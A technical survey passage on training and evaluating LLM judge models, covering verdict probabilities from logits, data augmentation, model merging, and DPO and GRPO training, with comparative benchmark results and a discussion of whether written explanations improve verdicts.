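A judge's written verdict hides how close the decision was, but the model's token probabilities show it. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) reads the verdict from the model's final-layer scores, called logits, for the possible verdict tokens. If the logits for "1" and "2" are z₁ and z₂, then

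P(response 1 is better) = e^z₁ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂) = σ(z₁ − z₂).

This is the same sigmoid as in the Bradley-Terry model. With z₁ = 2.0 and z₂ = 0.6, the difference is 1.4 and the probability is 0.80. A third verdict such as "Tie" adds a third term to the denominator. To reduce position bias, a user can repeat the calculation with the responses swapped and average each response's two probabilities. A response that gets 0.80 when it comes first and 0.60 when it comes second has an average of 0.70.

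JudgeLM's verdict depends on two scores, so calculating the probability that response 1 wins takes an extra step. That probability is the sum of the probabilities of all score pairs in which the first score is higher.

For an explanation-first judge, the calculation gives the probability of a verdict after one particular explanation. That probability is usually close to 0 or 1 because the explanation already favors one response. Sampling several explanations and averaging the probabilities gives a better estimate. For example, if five explanations lead to probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.99 and 0.02 for response 1, the average is 0.79. This requires the judge to generate five full explanations per pair.

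### Swapped pairs and optional references

Zhu and colleagues made three changes to JudgeLM's training data, each aimed at a particular failure. They tested the changes with the same 7-billion-parameter model and 3,500 records.

Swap augmentation addresses position bias by adding copies of the training records with the responses and scores swapped. It raised consistency, the share of pairs with the same result in both orders, from 73.5% to 78.9%. Agreement with GPT-4 rose only from 75.9% to 76.5%, which could be chance in a test of 5,000 pairs. Training on 10,000 records without swapping gave about the same consistency, 78.3%, but better agreement, 78.9%. Swapping therefore makes a judge more stable with little extra effort, but it doesn't replace new comparisons.

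A small judge can't recognise a false statement about a subject it knows nothing about. Reference support addresses this by including a reference answer in the prompt of some training records. A user can also change the judge's standard later by supplying a different reference.

Reference drop addresses a problem that reference support creates. A judge that has seen only one kind of prompt in training may do badly with the other, which Zhu and colleagues call format bias. They therefore replace a random selection of the records that have references with the versions that don't. The results for the two methods belong together:

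| References in training | References in testing | Agreement with GPT-4 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 75.9% | 73.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 80.2% | 81.2% |
| No | Yes | 73.1% | 67.8% |
| Yes | No | 75.7% | 73.4% |
| Randomly dropped | No | 76.9% | 77.1% |
| Randomly dropped | Yes | 80.4% | 81.2% |

References help a lot when the judge has trained with them. Without that training, adding a reference made the judge worse and shifted its results towards the first response in 29% of pairs. The table shows format bias in only one direction, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as a problem in both. A judge trained with references and tested without them did almost exactly as well as one that had never seen any. Dropping references at random still seems worthwhile, because one model then handles both cases with no visible loss in performance.

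The benefit of the three changes is less clear with all 100,000 training records. Zhu and colleagues report results at that scale for plain models and, separately, for models with all three changes. When tested without references, the 7-billion-parameter model with the changes agreed with GPT-4 on 81.1% of pairs, compared with 83.7% for the plain model. Its consistency was 83.6%, compared with 82.6%. The 13- and 33-billion-parameter models show the same pattern, with agreement lower by 1.5 and 1.0 points and consistency higher by 2.0 and 3.4 points, respectively. If the two sets of results are comparable, the three changes together make the models more consistent and able to use references, but slightly reduce agreement when there is no reference, a drop that does not appear in the small ablations.

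### Choosing explanations by rejection sampling

The target also needs an explanation, which can come from a strong teacher or from the model being trained (the student). *Self-Taught Evaluators* used rejection sampling, which keeps the student's explanations only if they reach the right verdict. Zangooei and colleagues keep two of the student's explanations for each pointwise item, and use one from a teacher, DeepSeek-R1, only if the student never reaches the correct verdict.

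Under the loss described above, the advantage of explanations in the student's own words is that less of the training goes into changing the student's style. The student already gives these words a high probability, so their gradients are small. Islam and colleagues make a similar argument for putting less weight on reasoning that the model wrote itself.

*Why2Speak* gives a different reason, which is to avoid explanations written to fit a known label. Its training set contains only reasoning that the untrained model wrote without being given the answer and that led to the correct decision. As in *Self-Taught Evaluators*, some of this reasoning may still have reached the correct decision by luck.

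As a side effect, falling back to a teacher also concentrates the teacher's explanations on the hard items, because the student's own explanations cover the items it can already judge. The student must therefore learn unfamiliar reasoning in an unfamiliar style on the hard items, often from few examples.

### Training on both formats

Many users want a judge that can compare two responses and also score one, and there are two obvious ways to get it. Joint training mixes both kinds of record in one training set. Merging trains a separate model on each kind and then averages their parameters:

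θ_merged = λθ_point + (1 − λ)θ_pair

*Prometheus 2* compares these methods on Mistral-7B and the larger Mixtral-8x7B. Its final models use a variant of merging called DARE, which randomly drops part of each model's parameter changes and scales up the rest. In the results below, the pointwise figures are average correlations with GPT-4's scores on three benchmarks, and the pairwise figures are average agreement with human choices on three other benchmarks.

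| Training | Mistral-7B pointwise | Mistral-7B pairwise | Mixtral-8x7B pointwise | Mixtral-8x7B pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested format only | 0.539 | 72.6% | 0.625 | 75.4% |
| Joint | 0.485 | 73.1% | 0.595 | 75.3% |
| Merged | 0.624 | 73.5% | 0.670 | 79.2% |

Merging scored best in every column, while joint training made pointwise scoring worse than training on that format alone. Averaging alone doesn't explain the benefit. When *Prometheus 2* merged two pairwise models trained with different random seeds, pairwise accuracy was 72.2%, slightly below that of a single model. Two merged pointwise models also did slightly worse than one.

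In *EasyJudge*, Li and Sun (2024) used the same approach for an 8-billion-parameter judge. They trained one model on 5,000 pairwise records and another on 10,000 pointwise ones, and borrowed swapping and reference drop from JudgeLM. The merged judge scored 71.8% on PandaLM's test set, compared with 71.0% for JudgeLM-7B. Li and Sun don't report the scores of the two models before merging, so this result adds little evidence that merging helps.

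Zangooei and colleagues found the opposite ranking. Their method, Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation, starts with a labelled pointwise item. One model writes a second response to the same question, meant to get the opposite label. Another model then compares the two responses in both orders, and the pair enters the training set only if both verdicts match the intended labels. In one example, the question is how to pickpocket a stranger. The original response gives some advice and fails the safety criterion, while the new response is a refusal and passes.

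Zangooei and colleagues raised Qwen3-8B's average F1 score on single responses from 87.9 to 90.4 by adding these pairs to the pointwise training items. Merging did worse than this joint training on all six criteria. Its average rose with the weight on the pointwise model, from 81.3 at λ = 0.25 to 83.4 at 0.5 and 86.6 at 0.75. Zangooei and colleagues didn't try weights between 0.75 and 1, where the best merge may lie.

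Their explanation for the difference uses a simple approximation. Near the starting model, they treat each format's loss as a bowl, with a lowest point and a steepness h in each direction. If w is the share of pointwise records in the mixture, joint training ends, along any one direction, at

θ_joint = [w h_point θ_point + (1 − w) h_pair θ_pair] / [w h_point + (1 − w) h_pair].

Suppose the pointwise optimum is at 0, the pairwise optimum is at 1, and w and λ are both 0.5. Merging always ends at 0.5. If the pointwise loss is ten times as steep as the pairwise loss, joint training ends at 0.09, close to the pointwise optimum. If the pairwise loss is ten times as steep, joint training ends at 0.91, but moving away from 0 then raises the pointwise loss relatively little. The two methods give the same result only if the losses are equally steep. Joint training can therefore learn about the criterion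 from the pairs without moving as far as merging does in directions that matter mainly to the pointwise task.

When data is limited, merging has the advantage that averaging separately trained models cancels some of their random errors. With equal weights, the variance of the merged model is (1 + ρ)/2 times that of a single model, where ρ is the correlation between the two models' errors. Merging halves the variance if the errors are independent, but reduces it by only 5% if ρ is 0.9. The errors should be highly correlated when the pairs are built from the pointwise items, so merging would help little in that case.

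This makes the two results compatible in principle, since the better method depends on how the pairs relate to the pointwise items. But the pairs in *Prometheus 2* reuse the instructions and responses of its pointwise set, and only the written feedback is new. Zangooei and colleagues incorrectly say that it used separate datasets, which would keep the errors independent.

The kind of pair is a more likely cause. *Prometheus 2* paired existing responses that had different scores on a 1-to-5 scale, and such responses can differ in many ways. Zangooei and colleagues wrote the second response to reverse one yes-or-no label. Their pairs are less minimal than they suggest, since a refusal also differs from an answer in tone and content. The two studies also differ in base model, amount of data and scoring scale, and neither tested both kinds of pair under the same conditions.

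The 2.5-point gain over pointwise training has other possible causes. The joint training set has nearly twice as many examples, and the new responses add labelled data even without the pairing. Adding them as ordinary pointwise items would have shown whether the pairwise format matters. On the correctness criterion, the same question can appear in training and testing with different answers. A generated training answer with the opposite label may then resemble the test answer, which could account for some of the 3.3-point gain on that criterion.

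*Prometheus 2* is the more relevant study for someone who needs a pairwise judge, because Zangooei and colleagues never tested their models on pairs. Merging its pairwise model with a pointwise one raised pairwise accuracy by a modest 0.9 points for Mistral-7B and by 3.8 points for Mixtral-8x7B.

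## Training on right and wrong judgments with DPO and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the judge only on correct judgments. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning LLM-as-a-Judge for Preference Alignment*, explain why this can fail. The correct judgment for one pair may be that answer 1 has a logical error and answer 2 is better, while the correct judgment for another pair is the same sentence with the numbers swapped. A model can reduce its SFT loss on both by learning their shared wording, without getting better at finding the error. A wrong judgment of the same pair may use almost the same words but attribute the error to the other answer, so comparing it with the correct judgment isolates that difference.

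Direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning both train on wrong judgments as well as right ones. The developer usually collects the judgments for DPO before training starts, while in reinforcement learning the judge generates new ones throughout training. Neither method needs anyone to grade an explanation, because the preference label is enough to tell a right verdict from a wrong one.

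### Sorting judgments by their verdicts

Ye and colleagues built their judge, Con-J, from Qwen2-7B-Instruct. For each pair of responses, they sampled eight judgments from the untrained model and compared the verdicts with the label. They used judgments with the right verdict as positive examples and those with the wrong verdict or no clear verdict as negative ones. They also counted judgments that reached the 512-token limit as negative. Without that rule, the outputs kept getting longer during training.

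Sampling produces a contrast only if the eight verdicts differ. If the model judges a pair correctly 90% of the time, all eight verdicts are right with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%, and the pair can't be used. Pairs that the model always gets wrong drop out too, as in *Self-Taught Evaluators*. Ye and colleagues therefore also told the model which response was better, once truthfully and once falsely, and asked for a judgment to match. Without these hints, accuracy fell from 72.4% to 61.3% on creative writing, from 85.0% to 77.4% on mathematics and from 70.1% to 68.2% on code.

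*Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model for the same purpose. This model receives the verdict opposite to the judge's, whether the judge was right or wrong, and writes the reasoning for it.

### The DPO loss

Let x be the prompt, j⁺ a right judgment and j⁻ a wrong one. Let π be the judge in training and π₀ a frozen copy of the model it started from, called the reference. The loss for one pair of judgments is

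L_DPO = −log σ( β log [π(j⁺|x) / π₀(j⁺|x)] − β log [π(j⁻|x) / π₀(j⁻|x)] )

The first logarithm measures how much more likely the right judgment has become since training began, and the second does the same for the wrong judgment. Dividing by the reference probability corrects for the low probability that a long or unusual judgment has regardless of its quality. The sigmoid σ comes from the Bradley-Terry model, so the loss treats the two terms as scores and trains the model to give the right judgment the higher score.

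At the start, both terms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training raises the log-probability of the right judgment by 2 and lowers that of the wrong one by 3, the scores differ by 0.5, σ(0.5) is 0.62, and the loss falls to 0.47. The gradient shrinks as the gap grows, so training concentrates on pairs of judgments that the model does not yet separate. A smaller β requires a larger change in probability for the same gap, so it lets the judge move further from the reference.

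Only the difference counts, which creates a problem. If the right judgment's log-probability falls by 5 and the wrong one's by 10, the loss is again 0.47, although the judge has become less likely to write either. Most DPO judges therefore add the SFT loss on the right judgment, with a weight α:

L = L_DPO + α L_SFT

Ye and colleagues observed this problem when they left out the SFT term. The average score of right judgments fell to −2.37 on mathematics, compared with −0.73 on creative writing and −0.46 on code. Mathematics was also the only subject on which the SFT term improved accuracy. They set α to 10⁻⁶ because all their judgments share a fixed format, which a larger weight would quickly over-reinforce. For *Atla Selene Mini*, Atla tried 0.5 and 1 and chose 1, so there is no standard value.

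### Three judges trained with DPO

Ye and colleagues trained Con-J and a scalar reward model from the same base model on the same human-labelled pairs, so the two can be compared more directly than usual. They used about 120,000 pairs for creative writing and 50,000 each for mathematics and code. Con-J was 72.4% accurate on creative writing, 85.0% on mathematics and 70.1% on code, compared with 69.4%, 84.8% and 69.4% for the scalar model. Only the difference on creative writing was statistically significant. Without the hinted judgments, Con-J was less accurate than the scalar model on all three, so how the developer collects the judgments can matter as much as the loss.

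Training on the right judgments alone, with the SFT loss, raised accuracy by less than two points over the untrained model in every subject. This is weak evidence against SFT in general, because the model had generated those judgments itself and already assigned them high probability. Judgments from a stronger teacher would have changed the model more.

SFR-Judge, from Salesforce, uses such a teacher. In *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) sampled 20 judgments per prompt from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and sorted them by whether the verdict was correct. They trained judges with 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters on 680,000 pairs of outputs, which cover pairwise comparison, scoring and yes-or-no classification. About 70% of the pairs contrast full judgments with explanations. Another 15% contrast bare verdicts, so that training gives enough weight to the few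 tokens that state the decision. In the last 15%, the judge reads a correct judgment and must reconstruct the responses it evaluated. The original responses serve as the positive example and a weaker model's attempt as the negative one.

Wang and colleagues tested these choices with the 8-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy over seven pairwise benchmarks was 71.3% before training, 73.2% with SFT only and 80.9% with the full method. Removing only the bare verdicts lowered the full method's accuracy to 76.3%, and removing only the reversed task lowered it to 80.3%. The bare verdicts account for a large part of the gain, even though the tested judge writes an explanation. The reversed task adds little. DPO helped much less with scoring, where the correlation with reference scores rose from 0.55 to 0.66 with SFT and to 0.68 with the full method. The pairwise figures are slightly inflated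 for all the judges because, on every benchmark except RewardBench, Wang and colleagues ran both presentation orders and reported the better result.

A judge of this kind can also be trained further for a narrower task. Wang and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter version further on 12,500 comparisons of answers based on supplied documents. With β at 0.01, it scored 55.6% on a benchmark for that task, while an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the same extra training scored 45.2%.

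Selene Mini starts from the same Llama model and uses the combined loss, with explanations in 70% of its training pairs and bare verdicts in the rest. Atla reports that it averages 0.756 over three types of task, compared with 0.749 for the 8-billion-parameter SFR-Judge and 0.660 for the untrained model. Selene Mini's lead over SFR-Judge comes from scoring single responses. SFR-Judge does better on the six pairwise benchmarks in Atla's comparison, averaging 78.7% to Selene Mini's 77.5%. On LFQA, which tests judgments of long answers, both score about 69% while the untrained model scores 73%, so training a judge on a broad mixture can still make it worse at some tasks.

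### Rewarding correct verdicts

The judgments in a DPO dataset come from the starting model or a teacher, and they grow out of date as the judge changes. Reinforcement learning avoids this by sampling from the current judge. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each pair of responses, the judge writes a group of judgments, often eight. Each gets a reward r of 1 if its verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then calculates an advantage for each judgment, which measures how much better it did than the rest of its group:

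Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Suppose that six of the eight judgments are right. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.433. Each right judgment has an advantage of 0.25 / 0.433 = +0.58, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.75 / 0.433 = −1.73. Some versions don't divide by the standard deviation, which leaves advantages of +0.25 and −0.75.

| Right verdicts out of 8 | Scaled: right / wrong | Unscaled: right / wrong |
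|---|---|---|
| 4 | +1.00 / −1.00 | +0.50 / −0.50 |
| 6 | +0.58 / −1.73 | +0.25 / −0.75 |
| 7 | +0.38 / −2.65 | +0.13 / −0.88 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

The rarer outcome always gets the larger advantage, in absolute value. When all eight verdicts are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the group doesn't change the judge. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) As a judge improves, more of the computation is wasted on such groups. At 90% accuracy on a pair, 43% of groups of eight are all right or all wrong, and at 99% accuracy, 92% are.

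Training makes judgments with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. Let ρᵢ be the probability of judgment i under the updated judge divided by its probability when the judge wrote it. GRPO maximises the average of

min( ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ )

and usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model. With ε at 0.2, for example, a right judgment stops contributing once it is 1.2 times as likely as before, which prevents one small batch from changing the judge too much.

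Dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages for any reward with just two values, whether they are 1 and 0 or 1 and −1. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared these two schemes. Changing the 0 to −1 moved the score from 85.7 to 85.4 on RewardBench, from 42.0 to 44.9 on JudgeBench and from 48.3 to 42.0 on FollowBenchEval, a test with 205 pairs. If *J1*'s version of GRPO included the usual scaling, most of these differences are probably random variation between training runs, and gaps of a few points between other judges on small benchmarks deserve the same suspicion.

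All the tokens in a judgment also share one advantage, so when a judgment misreads response 1 but still reaches the right verdict, training reinforces the misreading. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) criticizes this shared advantage and adds that the reward ignores any written feedback in the dataset.

### J1 and consistency across orders

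Whitehouse and colleagues, at Meta, trained J1 from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They used 22,000 synthetic pairs. In most of them, the worse response answers an altered version of the question, as in *Self-Taught Evaluators*. EvalPlanner, an earlier judge, had two rounds of DPO on the same pairs, starting from the same base models. At 8 billion parameters, J1 beat EvalPlanner 85.7 to 83.0 on RewardBench, 73.4 to 68.1 on RM-Bench and 42.0 to 30.2 on JudgeBench. At 70 billion, J1's advantage was smaller, and it scored slightly lower than EvalPlanner on RewardBench. The two judges also use different prompts, but J1 did about as well with an EvalPlanner-style prompt, so the training method is the more likely cause of the difference.

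J1 puts both orders of each pair in the same training batch, so the reward can depend on consistency. In one version, the judge earns the reward only if it is right in both orders. For the small model on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of responses with checkable answers, the share of verdicts that flipped when the order changed fell from 36.8% to 28.7% with this reward. Consistent accuracy, the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders, rose from 39.1% to 43.9%. Accuracy in a single order did not improve (59.2% before and 58.4% after).

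Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a pointwise J1, which scores each response separately. It earns a reward if the better response gets the higher score, so pairwise labels are a convenient way to train it. It reached a consistent accuracy of 53.8% on the same benchmark, with ties on 9.4% of pairs, and they conclude that it outperforms the pairwise version. That advantage depends on the measure. Breaking ties at random would bring the pointwise judge to 58.5%, practically the same as the 58.8% that the pairwise judge without the consistency reward averages over the two orders. Uncertainty leads the pairwise judge to change its verdict when the order is reversed, while the pointwise judge gives ties.

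### JudgeLRM, RM-R1 and the small judges of 2026

In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on the 100,000 JudgeLM training records. Their judge gives each response a score. The reward is 2 points if the scores favour the right response and −1.5 if they don't, with smaller rewards for matching GPT-4's exact scores, for a score gap at least as wide as GPT-4's and for correct formatting.

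They also trained the same models on the same records with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). On JudgeLM's own test set, where the labels come from GPT-4, the two methods gave similar results for the 7-billion-parameter model, with 83.7% agreement for GRPO and 82.0% for SFT. The gap was wider on PandaLM's human-labelled test set, where that model reached 78.3% with GRPO and 73.6% with SFT, and the smaller model reached 77.7% and 70.6%. This suggests that the models trained with SFT learned to match GPT-4's judgments about as well, but learned less that carries over to human preferences. The algorithm may not be the only cause of the difference, though, since explanations in the JudgeLM data normally follow the scores, while the GRPO judge reasons before it scores.

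Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, found that reinforcement learning alone did not bring out the full reasoning ability of an ordinary chat model. They therefore began with SFT on 8,700 judgments written by stronger models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They then used GRPO on preference data that included a cleaned part of the Skywork pairs. The judge is prompted to classify the question first. For mathematics or code, it solves the problem itself before evaluating the responses. For ordinary chat, it writes its own weighted criteria.

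Averaged over three benchmarks, the RM-R1 models built from Qwen2.5 scored 73.9 at 7 billion parameters, 77.8 at 14 billion and 81.2 at 32 billion. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork scalar reward model, which is simpler and faster, scored 77.5 on the same benchmarks, well ahead of the smallest RM-R1.

Judges smaller than this appeared in 2026. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JURIST*, trained Qwen3-1.7B to choose between two programs that attempt the same task. Unit tests supply the labels, and a tournament of up to eight comparisons picks one program from several candidates. The training problems are older and easier than those the judge will meet. Qin and colleagues therefore learn a weight for each kind of training problem, using a small "meta" set of newer problems. After each training step, the weight of an example changes in proportion to

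learning signal × alignment

For GRPO, the learning signal is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the judge's chance of being right. The signal is 0.5 at p = 0.5 and zero when the judge is always right or always wrong, as with the uniform groups above. The alignment is positive if learning from the example also reduces the loss on the meta set, and negative if it increases that loss.

On 131 test problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, JURIST selected a program that passed all its tests 84.7% of the time, compared with 83.4% for the same judge without weights. On hard problems the figures were 71.6% and 69.0%. Qin and colleagues call both gains significant over ten runs, but every run used the same trained models and the same problems. With only 61 hard problems, a gain of 2.6 points amounts to between one and two problems. The gain from the full training, a supervised warm-up followed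 by GRPO, is more convincing, because the untrained model reached only 79.9% overall and 62.0% on hard problems. In one evaluation, JURIST also matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 on hard problems, at 73.8%, for $0.23 instead of $106.

*JudgePanel* (2026), another compact judge, addresses a problem with combining several rewards. Suppose a judgment earns 1 for a right verdict and 1 for being concise. A right but rambling judgment and a wrong but concise one both total 1, so ordinary GRPO gives them the same advantage. *JudgePanel* scales each reward within the group before adding them. If six of eight judgments are right and four are concise, the right but rambling judgment gets 0.58 − 1.00 = −0.42 and the wrong but concise one gets −1.73 + 1.00 = −0.73. This scaling distinguishes the two, although a developer who cares mainly about verdicts would still want to give the verdict reward more weight.

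### Comparing SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning

Most published judges differ in base model, data and training method, so their headline scores are weak evidence about the method. Each row below compares judges with the same base model and preference data, although the judgments written for that data can differ. All figures are percentages, and only those in the same row are comparable.

| Study and test | Base model | Untrained | SFT | DPO with SFT term | Reinforcement learning |
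|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFR-Judge, seven pairwise benchmarks | Llama-3.1-8B | 71.3 | 73.2 | 80.9 | – |
| Con-J, creative writing | Qwen2-7B | 53.6 | 54.6 | 72.4 | – |
| Con-J, mathematics | Qwen2-7B | 63.4 | 64.2 | 85.0 | – |
| JudgeLRM, PandaLM | Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 | 73.6 | – | 78.3 |
| J1 and EvalPlanner, RewardBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5 | – | 83.0 | 85.7 |
| Think-J, RewardBench | Llama-3-8B | 68.8 | 74.8 | 83.2 | 84.1 |
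| Think-J, RewardBench | Qwen2.5-7B | 77.4 | 79.8 | 83.3 | 85.3 |

Adding wrong judgments to the training data helped in every study that tested it, usually by a lot. Reinforcement learning beat DPO by 0.9 to 2.7 points on RewardBench. That gain could be partly chance, though J1's lead on JudgeBench is much larger.

Think-J is the only one of these studies to compare all three methods, and its full results are less consistent than the table suggests. Huang and colleagues used about 9,800 records, mostly from HelpSteer2-Preference. SFT on verdicts without reasoning scored 83.5 with Qwen, the same as DPO, but 54.6 with Llama, far below the untrained model. A scalar reward model scored 83.9 with Llama, almost as good as GRPO, but only 77.3 with Qwen. PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a second model to predict rewards, did worse than GRPO with both models. PPO's four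 category scores for Qwen are identical to those for SFT with reasoning, so one set is probably a copying error and the 79.8 in the table may be wrong.

In principle, DPO and reinforcement learning need only preference labels, but starting with a small number of good explanations seems to help. Huang and colleagues first trained their judge on 707 difficult and varied comparisons with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Without this step, GRPO with Llama reached 80.8 instead of 84.1. Training sets range from under 10,000 records for Think-J and 22,000 pairs for J1 to 680,000 for SFR-Judge. Much of that difference comes from how many tasks the judge has to cover, so it isn't evidence that reinforcement learning needs less data.

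Reinforcement learning needs more generation during training. Generating eight 500-token judgments for each of 20,000 pairs produces 80 million tokens per pass. DPO also requires sampled judgments, but a developer can generate them once and reuse them while adjusting β and α. The reported training times are modest in both cases. Atla trained Selene Mini in 16 hours on eight H100 graphics processors, and Qin and colleagues trained their much smaller judge in 13 hours on two A100s, or 16 hours with the learned weights.

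Longer judgments are not reliably better. J1's judgments settled at around 500 tokens. When Chen, Hu and colleagues added a reward for longer reasoning, JudgeLRM's agreement with people stayed the same and its F1 score fell from 75.1 to 71.3. JURIST's training shortened its judgments from 5,700 tokens to 1,200 while accuracy rose. In the same test, the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 wrote 4,000 tokens per judgment and took 18 minutes for an evaluation that JURIST finished in 7 minutes.

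## What the explanations add to the verdict

Explanations make a judge slower and its training data more expensive. People claim three benefits for them: a judge reaches better verdicts if it writes an explanation first, training on explanations produces a better judge than training on labels alone, and an explanation shows the reader why the judge chose as it did. Each claim needs its own evidence, because none implies the others. For example, writing an explanation first might improve verdicts simply by giving the model more computation before it decides, even if the written reasons have little to do with the decision.

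### Writing an explanation before the verdict

Alibaba's Qwen3 models have a "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues compared this mode with the ordinary one on three small models that had no special training as judges. They used the same prompts in both modes and showed the models every RewardBench pair in both orders.

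| Model | Mode | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Ordinary | 64.0 | 44.5 | 47.8 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Thinking | 83.0 | 46.6 | 48.1 | 70.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Ordinary | 86.5 | 46.6 | 71.6 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Thinking | 93.0 | 60.1 | 71.7 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | Thinking | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 |

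Thinking raised the average of the four categories by about 10 points at every model size. Scores on Reasoning, which is largely mathematics and code, rose by 19 to 21 points, presumably because the judge can work out the answer and compare it with the responses. Safety scores hardly changed for the two smaller models. Whether a response should refuse a request depends on a policy, and a model can't derive the policy by thinking. A written scoring guide helped more on Safety, raising Qwen3-4B to 95.3 without any thinking. The smallest model scored slightly below chance on Chat-Hard and Safety, with or without thinking.

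Thinking took between 1.3 and 4.3 times as many arithmetic operations as the ordinary mode. Putting seven solved examples in the prompt took about eight times as many for Qwen3-4B and gained only 4.5 points. Thinking can still be slower than reading examples, even when it needs fewer operations, because a model reads its prompt in parallel but writes one token at a time. Thinking also raised the share of Qwen3-4B's verdicts that stayed the same when the two responses were swapped, from 83% to 91%.

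The 10-point gain probably doesn't extend to general human preferences. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested two later Qwen3-4B models, one trained to think and one not, in *R-Align*. The thinking model was 2.5 points more accurate on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. On two sets of human preferences, it was 0.3 points less accurate (HelpSteer3) and 1.1 points more accurate (PPE Preference). Both models wrote an explanation, so the test compares more reasoning with less rather than with none.

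Explaining before giving a verdict can also make a judge worse, depending on how the user extracts the verdict. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested four judges with and without a brief explanation before the judgment. They took the judgment to be either the most likely token or the probability-weighted average of the possible judgments. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons.

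Averaging a judge's possible scores by their probabilities can separate two responses that tie on the most likely score. Suppose a judge using a scale from 1 to 9 gives response A a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, and gives response B a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 6 with probability 0.4. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.4 and 6.6. The most likely scores from Llama-3.1-8B tied on 35% of RewardBench pairs, and the averages identified the better response in about 69% of those.

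An explanation tends to destroy this information, because it all but settles the judgment in advance. When Llama-3.1-8B scored single responses, the standard deviation of its judgment, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.101 without an explanation and 0.060 with one. For its direct choices between two responses, the figures were 0.318 and 0.215. The effect on accuracy was very different in the two formats, as these RewardBench results with averaged judgments show:

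| Judge | Choosing between two: explained | Choosing between two: unexplained | Scoring separately: explained | Scoring separately: unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.6 | 90.5 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2 | 68.6 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.9 | 59.1 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 69.7 | 48.8 | 64.6 | 75.2 |

The small judges needed to write an explanation when choosing between two responses. Without one, Prometheus-2-7B did no better than chance, perhaps because it had learned to write feedback first. But for all three small judges, the most accurate method on RewardBench was to score each response separately, with no explanation, and compare the average scores. Someone who needs only a ranking may therefore do better without explanations.

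That conclusion is less certain for newer models, because the explanations in this study were brief and the models had not learned to reason at length. Jayarao and colleagues didn't compare thinking with averaged probabilities, which may be the best way to use a judge that doesn't think. They did try several ordinary verdicts per pair, which took three times the computation and gained less than one point with Qwen3-4B.

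### Learning from human explanations

If human explanations are worth collecting, a judge that learns from them should beat one trained on the labels alone.

Hong, Yu and colleagues test this in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*. Their method uses one model in two roles:

1. The student reads the question and the two responses, and writes a judgment that ends in a verdict.
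2. The teacher is the same model with a human explanation of the correct choice added to its prompt. It writes nothing. It goes through the student's judgment and calculates, at each position, how likely it would have made each possible next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at every position.
4. In use, the judge receives no human explanation.

Let sₜ be everything the student has read and written before position t, and z the human explanation. The loss for a judgment of T tokens is

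L = (1/T) Σₜ KL( π(·|sₜ) ‖ π(·|sₜ, z) ), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q).

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Suppose the student is about to name a criterion and gives "clarity" and "correctness" a probability of 0.5 each. The human explanation mentions a factual error, so the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.9) = 0.51. It is close to zero at a position where any model would write "the". The loss treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed, and the teacher's parameters follow the student's slowly, which keeps training stable. The preference label doesn't appear in the loss, but the human explanation usually makes the right choice clear.

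Much of the loss comes from choosing criteria. In a sample of 102 judgments, the words that named and defined criteria made up 17% of the tokens but accounted for 44% of the total divergence. The loss therefore gives the model feedback on its choice of criteria, which a reward for correct verdicts does not.

Hong and colleagues then discard most of the positions. They measure uncertainty with entropy, H = −Σ p log p, and calculate how far the human explanation reduces it:

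ΔHₜ = H(π(·|sₜ)) − H(π(·|sₜ, z))

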